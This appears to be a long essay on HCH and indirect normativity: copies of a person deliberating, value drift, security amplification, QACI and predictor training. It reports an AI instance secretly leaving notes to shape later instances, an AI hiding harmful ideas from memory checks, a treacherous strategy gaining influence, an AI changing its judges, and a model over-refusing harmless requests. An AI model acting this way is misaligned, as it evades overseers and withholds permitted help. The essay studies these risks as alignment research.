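In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, when talking to itself, tended towards a state the company called "spiritual bliss". *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each speaker slightly amplified the other's positive tone, so a small bias grew with every turn.

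Ko and Geiping looked for similar patterns in 20-turn discussions of controversial topics. When a model talked to itself, the conversation tended to end in a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. When the researchers assigned no sides, each model settled at its own level of support for the statements under discussion. Grok 4.1 remained more supportive, and Claude Haiku stayed slightly opposed. The models' opinions did not simply become more extreme, so a bias can persist through a long conversation without growing.

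Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, measured how such conversations change models' stated beliefs. They had models talk to themselves for 60 messages, then gave six of the models survey questions with the conversation still in context. On average, the models described the world as better, safer, more enticing and more alive than before. They were also more likely to endorse moral relativism, the view that there is no single moral standard for everyone. Four of the seven models whose conversations they studied reached the spiritual bliss state.

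The conversations also led most of the models to give a larger share of safe responses to requests for dangerous scientific information, although Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless requests as before. For one model, a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less likely to succeed, so the spiritual content may not have caused the improvement. By the researchers' standard, the change was mostly for the better. Whether it was value drift depends on whether the model would have endorsed the beliefs it later stated if asked before the conversation, and the surveys did not measure that.

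A copy of Hugh who has answered 60 questions about one charity might end up with opinions that no fresh copy would share. If other copies hold a pointer to him, they can keep consulting him, and his opinions then affect many parts of the tree.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* considers a similar danger for AI systems with long-term memory, which can include shared codebases and Slack workspaces that work much like message boards. In its example, one instance of an AI dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare and secretly leaves a note to make later instances care more about it. Values that motivate an AI to influence its successors are especially likely to spread, because an instance that holds them has a reason to pass them on. Redwood Research called the risk speculative and said nobody had yet seen a clear example.

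Evidence from a message board overstates how fast an idea would spread in weak HCH, because hundreds of agents can read one post on a board and then add posts of their own. In a tree, each reply has only one reader, though that reader may see ten replies. In a chain, each message has one reader and each reader sees one message, so an idea that sometimes fails to pass will eventually disappear unless later readers come up with it again, as they do when they share a prior.

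Errors can spread between branches of a tree to some extent. A misleading reply may influence how a copy words his next question, and every copy below that question then works from his wording. Many copies may also read and reuse the same stored answer, much like a post on a board.

### Asking whether an answer is safe to read

Christiano suggests that before reading an answer, Hugh could ask a copy whether reading it might lead him to make a mistake. But the copy normally has to read the answer to find out, and an answer that would mislead Hugh will probably mislead the copy too, along with any further copies who read it.

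Hugh could allow the checker to reply only "safe" or "unsafe". That reply could not pass V on to Hugh, but a checker persuaded by V might still say "safe". A second checker would have to either read the same dangerous answer or judge from a single word. Redwood Research sees the same problem with asking an AI to inspect its own memory, since an AI that has come to endorse a harmful idea may choose not to report it.

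One way out of the regress is to show the checker how the answer changes a reader's beliefs instead of the answer itself. One copy could read the answer and report what he now believes, and a fresh copy could compare that with what Hugh believed before. If the reader now wants to give all his savings to a charity he had never heard of, the fresh copy can flag the change without reading the argument. But he would also flag the change in the man who gave up revenge. To tell whether a change of mind is good, he would need to know the reasons for it, which are in the text he is trying to avoid.

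Redwood Research suggests a checker without access to the long-term memory of the system it monitors, but warns that this checker may miss bad actions because it lacks context. In HCH, Hugh can consult fresh copies of himself as often as he wants, but they also lack context and may miss problems for the same reason.

### Splitting a dangerous text

Christiano uses the term *security amplification* for combining people into a group that is harder to mislead than any one of them. He hopes to do this by dividing a text until no copy sees enough of it to be misled. Let *k*ᴬ be the complexity of the simplest message that would mislead Hugh, and *k*⁰ the complexity of questions too simple to divide further. If *k*⁰ is lower than *k*ᴬ, the copies can divide every dangerous question into safe ones.

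To define complexity, Christiano imagines asking somebody to pick a question at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that the person picks Q, its complexity is

*k*(Q) = −log µ(Q)

so unusual questions are complex and common ones are simple. About half the time, the person picks a question by first thinking of another one and then choosing one of its subquestions. "When did it happen?" is simple on this measure because it can arise from a question about the Great Depression, the Spanish flu or almost any other event.

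Suppose every question leads to 16 subquestions. A subquestion is sure to be simpler than the original if nobody who sees it has more than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. This means it must leave out about five bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes/no question. This conflicts with the remedy for Hugh's problem with his tenant. If every copy receives the sentence about the old widow whom Hugh does not want to pressure, the original question is easy to guess. A general rule such as "suggest nothing Hugh would be ashamed of" reveals much less, but a leaf who has never heard of the widow may not see that it applies.

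Christiano would feel fairly safe if a person could handle 100 million random questions without being misled, but quite unsafe relying on 10³⁰. One person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, but Christiano thinks a dedicated search could cover far more. Choosing among 100 million questions takes about 27 bits, and choosing among 10³⁰ takes about 100. The 200-word messages in the flood-barrier example can easily contain several hundred bits, so a tree with the safety margin Christiano wants would have to use much shorter messages.

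Copies who see so little also lose abilities that depend on seeing the whole. Christiano's example is translation from French, which gets worse if no translator may look at a complete sentence. After enough divisions, the copies may only be able to suggest using a dictionary. He accepts this loss and hopes that enough people with these limits could still work out anything that needs working out. But the loss is especially serious if HCH is used to define what Hugh values, because Hugh noticed his dread of surgery by picturing the whole operation, and a copy who sees one word at a time could not do the same.

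Splitting a text among copies also protects the copies better than it protects the tree. Copies with pointers can carry out any computation, so a text could contain a program that they run symbol by symbol. The tree would then return whatever answer the program's author wanted, even though each copy was safe.

### Shorter messages and questions that end

A limit on message size is easier to apply, and it keeps long arguments out. But a copy who asks ten questions still reads up to 2,000 words, and those replies may all support the same mistaken view. The limit also makes omissions more likely. The reply about Hugh's building work was short, and a longer one might have mentioned that the noise drove tenants out.

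Christiano's fallback is to allow only well-founded questions, which removes a virus that persists only because each copy receives it from another. V would then have to start with a copy who thought of it himself or read it somewhere. But drift can still occur when the questions are well-founded. The charity tournament ends after thirty rounds and the questions about the tenant end after three levels, yet both give Hugh an answer he would not want.

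### A guarded person and a capable tree

Hugh could instead become harder to persuade. In his post on HCH, Christiano points out that a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests. He leaves open whether a prudent person can avoid this tradeoff.

With the weaker virus, each bad reply had a 20 per cent chance of affecting its reader, and the share of bad replies doubled at each level. If Hugh ignores 60 per cent of all surprising replies, that chance falls to 8 per cent and the virus dies out. But he also ignores 60 per cent of the surprising replies that are true. If a proof needs three surprising lemmas, all three get past this filter only 6 per cent of the time.

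Hugh loses far fewer good replies if he can tell good surprises from bad ones. If he ignores 60 per cent of the bad replies but only 5 per cent of the good ones, the virus still dies out and all three lemmas get through 86 per cent of the time. He can judge a lemma by checking its proof. An argument that he should care less about his tenant is harder to judge, because he has to rely on his own values, which the argument may have just changed.

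## Using the tree to define what a person values

Hugh can protect himself from a bad argument by declining to act on it. He loses that protection if he builds a machine whose goal is defined as whatever the tree concludes. If a badly worded question led the tree to recommend noisy building work above or below his tenant, the machine would start the work.

### From an answer to a goal

Christiano gives the general form of such a definition in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. He thinks that a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible world, could probably describe his preferences. But he does not know the function, and it probably has no simple specification. He therefore defines the utility of a world *w* indirectly:

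U(*w*) = how good he would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection

HCH is one candidate for the process of reflection that defines what a person values. The person at the root of the tree would receive a description of a world, consult his copies about it and reply with a number for its utility. An AI system should then choose the action with the highest expected utility.

Christiano's Arbital essay on considered judgment proposes a more direct approach. The machine asks "What should the machine do?" and does whatever the answer recommends, so the copies evaluate the consequences themselves and nobody has to write down a utility function. The copies may lack facts they need, such as the exact weight of Mars, if nobody has collected the evidence. Christiano doubts that this is a drawback. If a decision depends on the weight of Mars, the right advice is to measure it, and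 a definition that already included the result would not help a machine that hasn't measured it yet.

### A person with an unlimited computer

Christiano's 2012 proposal, which he summarized in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, lets an emulated human with powerful resources settle on values, and it does not require a tree. The definition has two parts. H is a mathematical description of a particular person, such as the simplest model that fits a detailed record of that person's behaviour or brain activity. T is an idealized computer with unlimited memory, which can be specified as simply as a version of Python that never runs out of space. The emulated person types programs into T and reads the results for as long as they like.

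Christiano explained that H probably outputs only a number, not a utility function, and that the AI system in the real world tries to control this number. H can simulate that system before choosing the number, and can choose a high one if the system replaces itself with a better design. H could use the number to control the AI's behaviour in detail.

The process is recursive only if H chooses to make it so. Christiano expected H to begin by creating a very pleasant place to work and a community to share it. Its members might be emulations of H, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. HCH instead fixes in advance who takes part, for how long, and what they may send one another.

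Objections to the 2012 version explain why someone might want those restrictions. One commenter thought it was far too hard for one person to create the other people, organize them into a productive society and prevent value drift in all of them, including the founder. Another pointed out that someone with unlimited computing power could create an attractive companion and put off the problem forever. A copy of Hugh with one day to answer a question about his tenant has no society to govern and can waste at most that day.

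Other objections apply even to a single day. Christiano admitted that H would soon notice being in a hypothetical situation, and that his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change if he discovered he was one. Deliberating under these conditions could therefore change the values it is supposed to reveal. A commenter added that if people's real values are partly selfish, the simulated people might tell the AI to benefit them instead of the originals. Hugh's copies face a version of this problem. A copy who asks himself what he wants for next year won't exist by then, so he has to answer on behalf of the original Hugh, whom he remembers being.

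The AI system has to draw conclusions about what H would say, but it does not have to run H and T, which nobody could do. In Christiano's example, people already suspect that H would disapprove of torture, so an AI that could reason as well as they do would avoid it. A critic replied by imagining that the designers replace the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can in practice recover the data, and add an instruction to search for the data that match it. The definition would still pick out the same person and the same number, and torture would still be bad according to it, but an AI that had only the definition could learn nothing about H.

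Christiano answered that the AI could borrow the models people use to predict one another, or ask people directly. The critic wondered what the AI would ask, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally. The hash shows that a definition can be correct but useless to a machine, and the same applies to an ideal tree with a billion copies.

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal specifies none of the details of extrapolating values and only formalizes how to delegate the work safely to a group of simulated people. Its alternative starts with neuroscience and a theory of how decision-makers reflect on themselves. The objection also applies to HCH, which specifies how copies exchange messages but leaves Hugh to decide what makes one set of values better than another. Christiano delegated that work deliberately, because he thought it better to concentrate on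 survival while a catastrophe threatened and leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

Christiano was also sceptical of reading values directly from behaviour. In a later exchange, he suggested that a person might consist of several processes with different preferences, which might change over time or develop differently depending on the order in which the person reflects. An observer who fitted a utility function to such a person could not test whether it was the right one, but could easily test a prediction of what the person will do this afternoon. The other researcher asked how any choice could be right or wrong if there were no real values that people imperfectly pursue. Christiano agreed that some utility functions would be good to maximize, but disagreed about how to find one. He wanted to let reflection run long enough to settle down, and hoped that it would.

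### A recorded day with a different question

In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson tried to write such a definition in full mathematics. Their scheme, the question-answer counterfactual interval or QACI, begins with a real interval of time in which Hugh receives a file containing a question, works on it in a room and saves his answer in another file. The definition then refers to the answer he would have saved if the first file had contained a different question.

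The scheme has to identify the two files within a mathematical description of the world, but it does not need an exact description of Hugh's brain. Orthogonal, the research organization where Leake and Persson did the work, lists the problem of locating the files, which it calls the "blob location problem", as a separate topic in *the QACI alignment plan*. It argues that files with a causal connection to a human are easier to identify than something like "diamonds", which would require a definition that still holds if our understanding of physics changes. Orthogonal acknowledges the drawback that the scheme gives power to the human in the interval, so if that person wanted as many diamonds as possible, QACI would produce diamonds.

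Hugh could use these intervals in a chain, with each day's answer serving as the next day's question. Each Hugh would know only what the previous one wrote down. He could also build a tree, although not quite the one Christiano describes, because the recorded day has no machine to answer him immediately. Hugh would have to end one interval with a list of questions and some notes, and a Hugh in another interval would combine the replies.

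In Slepnev's tree of ten levels and ten questions per copy, each of the 111,111,111 copies above the leaves would therefore need two days instead of one. This raises the total by only a tenth, to about 1.22 billion days, but roughly doubles the longest path, from ten days to nineteen, with nine days of dividing, one at the leaf and nine of combining. However, a Hugh who combines replies does not remember why he asked for them. If his dread of surgery came to him while he was choosing the questions and he left it out of his notes, the next Hugh would start without it.

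QACI is one half of a larger plan. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, posted in May 2023 under the name carado, calls for a formal goal that would lead to good worlds if pursued, and an AI system that takes such a goal and acts on it. Orthogonal called QACI its best candidate for the goal. Leake and Persson believed their formalization filled in most of the critical details. Even with a complete formula, the plan would still need the AI system, because most current systems learn from examples and feedback and don't take a mathematical goal as an input.

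### Training a predictor to stand in for Hugh

Predictor-based HCH, in which an algorithm's predictions replace the copies, is closer to what engineers can build. The Arbital essay describes how to train such an algorithm, which Christiano calls Predict, while it is in use.

Predict forecasts the next entry in a log, L, of questions and answers. To get an answer to Q, Hugh adds Q to the log temporarily and takes the forecast of what comes next:

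J(Q) = Predict(L + Q)

Each time Hugh asks a question, there is a one in a hundred chance that he also receives a randomly chosen training question. He spends a few days answering it with J's help, then permanently adds the question and his answer to the log. If he asks a thousand questions, he can expect about ten of these sessions, or perhaps a month's work.

Christiano points out that this first version fails because a question can be any file of up to a gigabyte, and nearly all such files are meaningless. Predict could be right about 99.999 per cent of random files and still be wrong about every question anyone would want to ask. The random choice might also affect Hugh. If he tosses 100,000 coins and they spell out a sensible question about scientific method, he may reasonably conclude that something is wrong and answer differently than he would if a colleague had asked.

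To fix this, Christiano has Predict learn which questions people ask. Every log entry now begins with a 0 if it contains a question with Hugh's answer, or a 1 if it contains only a question that somebody asked J. To choose a training question, Hugh adds a 1 to the log and lets Predict guess what would follow. In each session, he then logs, with equal probability, either his answer to that question or a random question that J answered during the session. If Predict guesses well, the training questions have the same distribution as the ones J has to answer, including those that Hugh asks while he works.

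Even a matching distribution rarely samples any particular question deep in the tree. Suppose Hugh always starts with the same question, every answer draws on nine further questions, and no question repeats. In each session J answers ten questions, the one that started it and the nine Hugh asks while working on the training question. In the long run, a tenth of the logged questions are the original one. Each of its nine subquestions makes up a hundredth, and the share of each question falls by a factor of ten with every further level. A particular question on the tenth level comes up, on average, once in ten billion draws.

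Hugh will never answer that question himself, so Predict has to generalize from similar questions. It can probably do this for complication rates, since clinical trials are much alike. Questions about values are harder, because the most important ones may concern situations unlike anything in the log. If Predict gave a strange answer to one of them, its overall record would hardly change.

### How an approximation reaches the wrong solution

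A perfect predictor would satisfy J = Rᴶ, but an imperfect one may not approach the solution Hugh wants, even when its errors look tolerable. The earlier example, which mixed independent thought with voting among three copies, had three solutions, in which Hugh was right about 7, 47 and 95 per cent of the time.

Suppose training has reached the solution at 95 per cent, and the designers then replace the perfect predictor with one that has a slight lean. When Hugh would give the right answer, it predicts the wrong one a tenth of the time. When he would be wrong, it predicts this correctly. If *p* is Hugh's chance of being right, each prediction he consults is right with probability *q* = 0.9*p*, and the equation becomes

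*p* = 0.06 + 0.9(3*q*² − 2*q*³)

The good solution no longer exists, and in the only one left Hugh is right about 7 per cent of the time. If the designers repeatedly retrain the predictor on Hugh's latest answers, he is still right 77 per cent of the time after ten rounds, but only about 7 per cent after thirty.

In this example the lean does far more harm than its size suggests, because Hugh's answers become the data for the next round. An engineer who compared the predictions with Hugh's answers would find good agreement in every round and nearly perfect agreement in the later ones, because the predictor gets Hugh's answer wrong only when Hugh is right, which by then is rare. For complication rates, the engineer could detect the decline in accuracy by checking the answers against clinical trials. But when the question is what Hugh values, there is nothing to check against except his answer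 under these same conditions.

### A person frozen at one moment

Hugh might accept the risk if he had some guarantee that further deliberation would improve his views. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, compared HCH with *logical induction*, a theory that offers such a guarantee. Logical induction assigns probabilities to claims, including mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a betting market in which many simple strategies trade on the claims, the prices serve as probabilities, and strategies that make money gain influence over later prices. The prices count as rational if no efficiently computable strategy can exploit them without limit.

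A logical inductor provably trusts its future opinions more than its present ones. Roughly, if it learned that it would be 90 per cent confident of a claim next year, it would have good reason to be about that confident now. Demski noted that HCH has no comparable guarantee. Consulting HCH about HCH only gives HCH again, so the definition describes an end point without showing that each step towards it is an improvement. If Hugh always contradicts his copy, for example, every added level reverses his answer, so a further step need not improve it.

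Demski compared the whole tree to a single moment of thought in logical induction, because the copies never learn from feedback. They can recommend a better method to one another, but no copy starts the day already skilled at using it. Demski argued that this matters because being the human in HCH is hard, since nobody automatically knows how to approach every question.

Logical induction is not ready to replace HCH, though. HCH requires only Hugh's answers to questions, while Demski did not know how to apply logical induction to a human. The market also learns from claims that are eventually settled, such as the result of a calculation, and nothing comparable settles whether Hugh should leave his tenant in peace.

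Christiano's reply contrasted deliberation with trial and error. Trial and error works eventually, but it optimizes whatever standard the designers use to score it, which may not be what anyone wants. He also expected that strategies with aims of their own would generally take over. Such a strategy could predict well until it had gained influence, then give a harmful answer when it mattered most. It would then lose influence, which limits how often it could do this, but a few times might be enough. Christiano described the drawback of deliberation as "who knows if it works", but its standards can come from the person who started it, and a strong enough person may be able to suppress such internal competition.

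Demski thought the line between the two was less sharp. Someone who weighs several hypotheses and gives more credit to those that predict well is using a form of trial and error, which most people would want in careful deliberation. He offered the standard of unexploitable prices as a theory of rational belief revision, and agreed that the algorithm itself would be unhelpful as a design.

Christiano's point is persuasive when applied to values. Someone would have to write the scoring rule, and if Hugh wrote it today, it would contain his current mistakes. But keeping his standards also preserves their faults. If bitterness is behind Hugh's wish to outlaw green shoes, every copy who judges the question starts out just as bitter.

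### Different trees, different values

The tree's rules about working time, message length and whether copies see the original question may also affect both its conclusions about Hugh's values and its accuracy on facts. In the tree about his tenant, short messages led to a recommendation to start renovating. If every question had included the widow's situation, the copies might have told him to wait until winter.

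Hugh would surely prefer the second tree, but only because he already cares about not pressuring her. If he always chooses the tree whose answer he likes, he will never let one correct him. If he has to choose before seeing the answers, he needs some other reason to prefer one set of rules. More time and fuller messages sound like improvements, but they also allow more value drift, and no length of day is obviously right.

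The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised this problem for idealized values in general. Different ways of idealizing a person may lead to different values, with nothing to make one of them authoritative. He considers letting the person's actual attitudes decide which idealization counts. Even if those attitudes settled the question, he sees a difficulty, perhaps a minor one, in giving the person's attitudes about procedures an unjustified amount of authority over his other attitudes. Hugh's procedural opinion that a week of thinking is better than a day is probably much weaker than his wish not to drive out an old woman, so it is odd that it could overrule her claim on him.

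Carlsmith illustrates the limits of deference with "galaxy Joe", a vastly enhanced version of himself. If he could create either galaxy Joe's favourite world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, the puppies would seem fairly safe, because he can see their appeal himself. A copy of Hugh is much less alien than galaxy Joe, but the tree's authority does not come from any single copy, and its conclusion after thirty levels might be as hard for Hugh to appreciate as galaxy Joe's favourite world would be for Carlsmith.

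Hugh could ask the copies in each tree which rules are best. If the day-long copies recommended a day and the week-long copies a week, he would still have two solutions, each consistent with itself. It would be more cautious to run many reasonable versions of the tree and rely only on the conclusions they share. The copies might all agree that he should not lie to his tenant, but disagree about whether he owes her another year in the flat. On the second question, it would be more accurate to say that his values do not yet settle the matter than to treat one tree's answer as his own.

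If, as Christiano hopes, almost every careful process led to nearly the same values, the choice of working time would hardly matter. But he also suggests that preferences may develop differently along different paths, which is a reason to doubt that they would converge. No experiment has compared the values that differently arranged trees of the same person would reach.

### When people can already see how it might fail

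Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, argued that indirect normativity cannot define human values because people already know how it could fail. The idealized thinkers might become twisted in their strange surroundings, give in to social pressure, or choose a "siren world", one that looks wonderful on inspection because it was selected for looking wonderful. Anyone who describes these outcomes as failures is using some standard of rightness other than the process itself.

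A commenter replied that the people inside can describe the failures too. They could develop a theory of what goes wrong, isolate parts of the process and examine them from outside. The process would then avoid any failure that someone can anticipate and fix. Armstrong regarded this as a nearly universal way of handing problems to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the failures himself, and did not trust idealized people other than himself to think of them, or to do so before they had changed. Including a wide variety of people would make it more likely that someone would notice each problem, but would also make it harder to keep the group's social life healthy.

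How this exchange applies to HCH depends on what Hugh knows when the designers copy him. His copies, even a billion of them, start out aware of siren worlds only if he has read about them. Another participant suggested a compromise in which people work out a critical set of considerations beforehand and leave the process to find the rest. That fits HCH well, since Hugh can do this work before he is copied.

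The commenter also asked why people now would be better able than their later selves to solve these problems. Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures on us better than the pressures on simulated people, and agree more with our present values than with those of our possible future selves. He would therefore settle questions about values early and leave technical ones for later.

His argument leaves HCH useful as evidence. A doctor can rely on a thermometer while knowing how it might break, because she does not define a fever as whatever the thermometer shows. Similarly, Hugh can treat the tree's answer as a strong reason to change his mind and still reject it if he finds that a question in the tree left out the widow. If the tree's answer defined his values, he could object only that somebody had run the tree incorrectly. But if the answer is only evidence, the machine needs some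 other account of what he values, and Hugh turned to the tree because he had none.

### What people actually conclude

Christiano later moved away from hypothetical deliberation and came to prefer defining values by what real people conclude once they have the space and security to think. An AI system would keep them safe, acquire resources and keep options open on their behalf, and do what they want when they have worked it out. He expected this to be safer and easier to implement than a formally defined hypothetical, though it would have its own complications.

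He gave two main reasons. It was unclear whether an AI capable of gaining power could reason about the abstract definition of 2012, which was the critic's point about the cryptographic hash. Such an AI should find it much easier to predict ordinary people in futures it already has to think about. His other concern, which he called more minor, was that hypothetical people in very unusual circumstances might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. Ideally, no participant would be able to tell from their surroundings that they were responsible for helping work out the utility function.

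One version uses a chain of delegation. Hugh leaves the judgment to his slightly later self, who leaves it to a later self, and so on. This resembles a chain of copies, except that each Hugh keeps what the last one learned, including skills nobody could put in a message. But he also ages, argues with his sister, and may change in ways the first Hugh would hate. Using short-lived copies was meant to prevent such changes.

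Defining values solely as whatever people end up concluding would be dangerous, because an AI could then succeed by changing the people. Christiano therefore sketched a further check. After each short period, such as an hour, people estimate what share of their value was lost by replacing their former selves with their new ones. At the end, when they are wise enough to understand everything the original AI understood, they score how well things turned out, from 0 to 100 per cent. The AI's utility is this final score multiplied by the share of value kept in each period.

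If the AI kills Hugh in one hour and puts a compliant robot in his place, that hour scores zero. Because the hourly scores are multiplied, good hours can't make up for it, though they could with a sum or an average. Small losses also compound. If Hugh loses one part in 100,000 every hour, 92 per cent is left after a year and only 7 per cent after thirty years. To keep the total loss over thirty years below 1 per cent, the average hourly loss has to stay under about four parts in a hundred million, and no one can judge a change in himself so finely. Christiano thought this way of combining the scores had many problems, but found the general direction promising.

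The check relies on people noticing when something has tampered with them. One commenter worried that small, hidden changes could build up until the corrupted judges approve of everything. Christiano agreed that the people checking each hour must be able to understand anything relevant that the AI understands, and considered this the main part of the safety problem. Another commenter defended hypothetical deliberation, arguing that it can be isolated from the AI. A system that starts with poor predictions of this deliberation may behave badly at first, but it can correct itself as its predictions improve. Real people, however, live alongside the AI, so its early mistakes may permanently change what they later conclude.

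Christiano acknowledged another weakness. People who have lived through one possible future may realize that something in their past was a mistake. But if saying so would lead the AI to choose a different future, in which they would never exist, they have a reason to keep quiet. A fresh copy of Hugh hasn't lived through any of it and has less to lose by being frank.

The later approach can still use such copies. Christiano accepted that real people could choose to hand some of their thinking to a digital process that predicts hypothetical people. Hugh could then ask the tree about the flat, read its advice to begin building work, and go downstairs to talk to his tenant before deciding.
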